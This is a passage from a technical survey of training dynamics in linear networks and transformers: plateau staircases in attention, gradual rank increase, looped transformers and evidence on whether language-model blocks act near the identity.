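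While a head learns an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the conservation laws keep its three factors at nearly equal size v. For long contexts and a suitable unit of time, v follows

dv/dt = λ²v²(1 − λv³).

Apart from constants, this is the equation for three equal scalar layers. Making the initial weights ten times smaller therefore makes the plateaus about ten times as long, whereas with merged matrices it only adds a fixed amount of time.

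If keys and queries have R dimensions per head, each head can learn R eigenvectors. Once a head's v_i has grown, it learns its remaining eigenvectors quickly. With D = 8, the loss had eight clear plateaus for R = 1, four for R = 2 and two for R = 4. Zhang, Singh and colleagues repeated the basic comparison with softmax attention and again found one drop in the loss when the key and query matrices were merged, and several when they were separate.

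The staircase also depends on the initial weights and the optimiser. With larger initial weights, the plateaus shorten and eventually disappear. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that linear attention learns all heads at the same time under spectral gradient flow, an idealised form of the Muon optimiser. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that when the query and key matrices start as small multiples of the identity, they keep the eigenvectors of the data, and training changes only how much they scale each one. Linear layers that start at the identity also keep the eigenvectors of a symmetric target.

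### Why attention learns one head at a time

Two-layer linear networks and linear attention both learn in stages when their weights start small, but for different reasons. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) trace the difference to how a hidden unit's output depends on its incoming weights.

In the linear network, the data determine the order of learning, because all hidden units grow fastest in the direction of the target's largest singular value. In linear attention, a head's output is quadratic in its key and query weights, and its growth resembles dv/dt = v², so a small initial lead becomes decisive. If two heads begin at 0.012 and 0.010, the larger one reaches 1 after about 82 time units, when the other is still below 0.06.

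This leads to two predictions, which the paper's simulations confirm. First, adding heads to linear attention shortens its plateaus, because the largest initial values are then closer together. Widening a linear network hardly changes its loss curve. Second, when the relevant singular values are all equal, linear attention has several plateaus, while a linear network has only one.

Part of the theory is much more general. Zhang, Saxe and Latham consider any layer that adds up the contributions of similar units, such as hidden neurons or attention heads. A critical point of a narrow network remains a critical point when suitably embedded in a wider network, and gradient flow preserves certain relations that make a wide network behave like a narrow one. Both results also hold for deep networks. However, their analysis of whether training moves from one such point to the next covers only two-layer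 models, and in two-layer tanh networks training appears not to do so in general.

### Gradual rank increase in transformers

*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) proves that training proceeds in stages for transformers with softmax and any number of layers, under the strong simplifying assumption that all attention matrices are diagonal and only they are trained. The network's output then depends on the attention weights only through products u_iv_i of two weights, and gradient flow conserves u_i² − v_i² for each pair.

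If all these weights start at a small scale α, training proceeds in stages, each lasting a time proportional to log(1/α). In each stage, at most one new product becomes appreciably nonzero. The rank of a query–key or value–output product therefore rises by at most one, in one head of one layer.

Besides a small initialization and diagonal matrices, the theorem assumes that no two products become active at the same time, that each stage ends at a strict minimum with respect to the active weights, and that small disturbances don't change where the stage ends. The paper checks the last two conditions in a toy model, not in a full transformer. The theorem also excludes ReLU and losses that push the weights to infinity.

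In softmax attention, the value–output product W_OW_V has to grow before the query and key weights can learn. When all scores are zero, the softmax gives every token the same weight, so W_V and W_O can learn from the average token. But while W_OW_V is zero, the scores have no effect on the output, so W_Q and W_K receive no useful gradient. This agrees with *Focus and Dilution* (2026), which analyses a model without diagonal matrices. In that model, other weights approach rank one within a time of order log(1/ε), while the query and key weights stay at their initial scale ε. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) covers the next stage, in which the query and key matrices grow and approach low rank as well.

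Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers with the Adam optimiser: image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They measured the stable rank, ‖W‖_F²/‖W‖², a smooth substitute for rank, of the change in W_QᵀW_K and W_OW_V since the start of training. It rose gradually and ended low compared with the stable rank of the initial matrices. Smaller initial weights led to lower stable ranks.

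These measurements concern the change in the weights. The trained matrices need not have low rank, because at standard initialization scales they still contain the random initial weights. The same is true of near-identity linear networks when training adds a small correction to larger initial noise.

### Looped transformers

For deeper models, a convergence theorem exists when all layers share their weights. A looped transformer applies the same layer L times. Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, study one with linear attention on the regression task above. Each pass can carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in the input,

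ŵ ← ŵ + A(β − Σ̂ŵ), with Σ̂ = (1/N) Σ x_nx_nᵀ,

where ŵ is the current estimate of w and A is a trainable matrix. Since β = Σ̂w, each pass multiplies the error w − ŵ by I − AΣ̂. After L passes the factor is (I − AΣ̂)^L. One can view this as a deep linear network with L equal layers and the target zero, except that Σ̂ differs from input to input.

Although the loss is not convex in A, Gatmiry and colleagues prove that gradient flow converges to a global minimum, where A is close to the inverse of the inputs' true covariance. Their proof bounds the gradient from below in terms of the excess loss, so the flow cannot stop anywhere else. Hardt and Ma's bound for layers near the identity works the same way.

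However, the solution is far from the identity. For long contexts, AΣ̂ is close to I, so the factor I − AΣ̂ is close to zero. With scalar inputs of variance 1 and 200 examples, Σ̂ typically differs from 1 by about 0.1, so each pass with A = 1 reduces the error about tenfold.

*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) notes that the loss bound of Gatmiry and colleagues is no better than the loss a single gradient step achieves. It proves a sharper bound, under which two or more loops beat the best one-layer model. Gatmiry and colleagues describe convergence to a multi-step solution as an open problem when the layers have separate weights.

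Softmax makes even one attention layer difficult to analyze. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) obtains fast global convergence, but it merges the key and query matrices and replaces plain gradient descent with a preconditioned version, which rescales the gradient.

### Are the blocks of language models near the identity?

A transformer block consists of an attention layer and a small feedforward network, each with a skip connection. It turns a hidden vector h into h + g(h), so the update g corresponds to A_j in a linear residual network. Researchers measure how much a block matters by deleting it, which replaces it with the identity. None of the theorems above predicts the results of these experiments.

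#### What happens when a block is missing

In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Song and colleagues deleted single blocks from DeepSeek-7B, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA2-13B without retraining and tested the models on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. Deleting an early block could lower the score by tens of percentage points, but for many blocks after the 18th, deletion made almost no difference.

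The later blocks also changed the direction of the hidden vectors less. Sun and colleagues report the angle between hidden vectors as a fraction of 180 degrees. In DeepSeek-7B it fell below 0.2 after the 18th block, and in LLaMA2-13B it was close to zero in the last third of the network. But 0.2 is a turn of 36 degrees, and a linear layer that turns a vector this far is at least 0.59 from the identity. An angle below 0.2 therefore does not by itself show that a block is close to the identity in the sense of the theorems.

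More direct evidence comes from the derivatives of the blocks in LLaMA2-7B, which look more like the identity matrix in deeper layers. But Sun and colleagues averaged these matrices over tokens, so off-diagonal entries that are positive for some tokens and negative for others would cancel, and the average can look closer to the identity than the individual matrices do.

They attribute the pattern to Pre-LN, the common practice of rescaling the hidden vector to a standard size before each attention layer and feedforward network. The updates then stay about the same size while the hidden vector grows. If each update had length 1 and an independent random direction, the hidden vector would have length 5 after 25 blocks, and the next update would turn it by only about 11 degrees. BERT-Large, which normalises after each addition instead, showed the opposite pattern, with its late blocks mattering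 most. The late blocks also mattered most in a small model that differed from its Pre-LN counterpart only in where it normalised.

Sun and colleagues' theorem about Pre-LN assumes that weights and hidden vectors are independent Gaussians, so it is not a theorem about training. It shows that if the variance of the hidden vectors grows exponentially with depth, the norm of the network's derivative stays below a constant. They conclude that the deep blocks approach the identity. A bounded norm alone does not imply this, because a product of any number of rotations has norm 1, even if none of them is close to the identity.

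Being near the identity gave no advantage in these experiments. Multiplying the normalised vector in block ℓ by 1/√ℓ made neighbouring blocks' hidden vectors differ more and improved predictions. In a model with a billion parameters, it lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 17.02 to 15.71.

Other studies disagree about which blocks are dispensable. In the 80-layer models of *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), deleting a deeper block did more damage, except for the first block, even with Pre-LN. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) measures the factor by which each block amplifies or shrinks relative errors. Blocks with a factor near 1 tended to be easier to remove, but the correlation was moderate (0.46), and such a block may still transform its input substantially. The easiest blocks to remove from the Mistral model were deep ones, while middle blocks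 were better candidates in the other models compared.

#### How the updates change with depth

Identity-like solutions are defined for networks of increasing depth, so deletions in one model cannot test for them. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) compared Pythia language models of different depths in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. As depth L increased, the average angle between successive hidden vectors in the middle blocks shrank roughly like 1/L. The angle was around 26 degrees in Pythia-410M, which has 24 blocks.

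An identity-like solution would have this scaling, but two findings do not fit such a solution. The first and last blocks turned the hidden vectors by nearly 90 degrees at every depth, and a linear layer that does this is a distance of about 1 or more from the identity. Neighbouring updates also pointed in directions that were only weakly related, whereas the equal-step solutions for linear targets move the signal along a smooth path. Liu and colleagues think the middle blocks make similar estimates whose errors partly cancel. In their fit to about 200 training runs, the part of the loss that depends on depth fell as L^{−1.2 ± 0.3}.

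#### Small updates that depend on each other

Blocks can make small updates and still depend strongly on one another. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measure this by running k neighbouring blocks together and subtracting everything that smaller subsets of them explain. For two blocks with updates g_1 and g_2, what remains is

g_2(h + g_1(h)) − g_2(h),

the change in the second update caused by the first. They divide its length by that of the last block's actual update.

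For linear layers I + A_j, the remainder for k layers is A_k ⋯ A_1h. If every A_j has norm at most C/L, the remainder's length is at most (C/L)^k‖h‖, so high-order interactions should be tiny in a deep identity-like network. The table shows Kim and Lim's results before and after training. For Amber-7B, the first row uses the earliest available checkpoint.

| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
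|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, untrained | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-410M, trained | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Amber-7B, early in training | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Amber-7B, trained | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

Before training, the interactions shrink by about half with each additional block, roughly as they would for linear layers with small A_j. After training, they no longer shrink this way. The numbers are not shares of an update. They can exceed 1 because the subtracted parts may point in other directions. Kim and Lim therefore also removed the joint component from the hidden vectors while the model was running. In all 35 combinations of model and k, this raised perplexity more than removing a random vector of the same length did.
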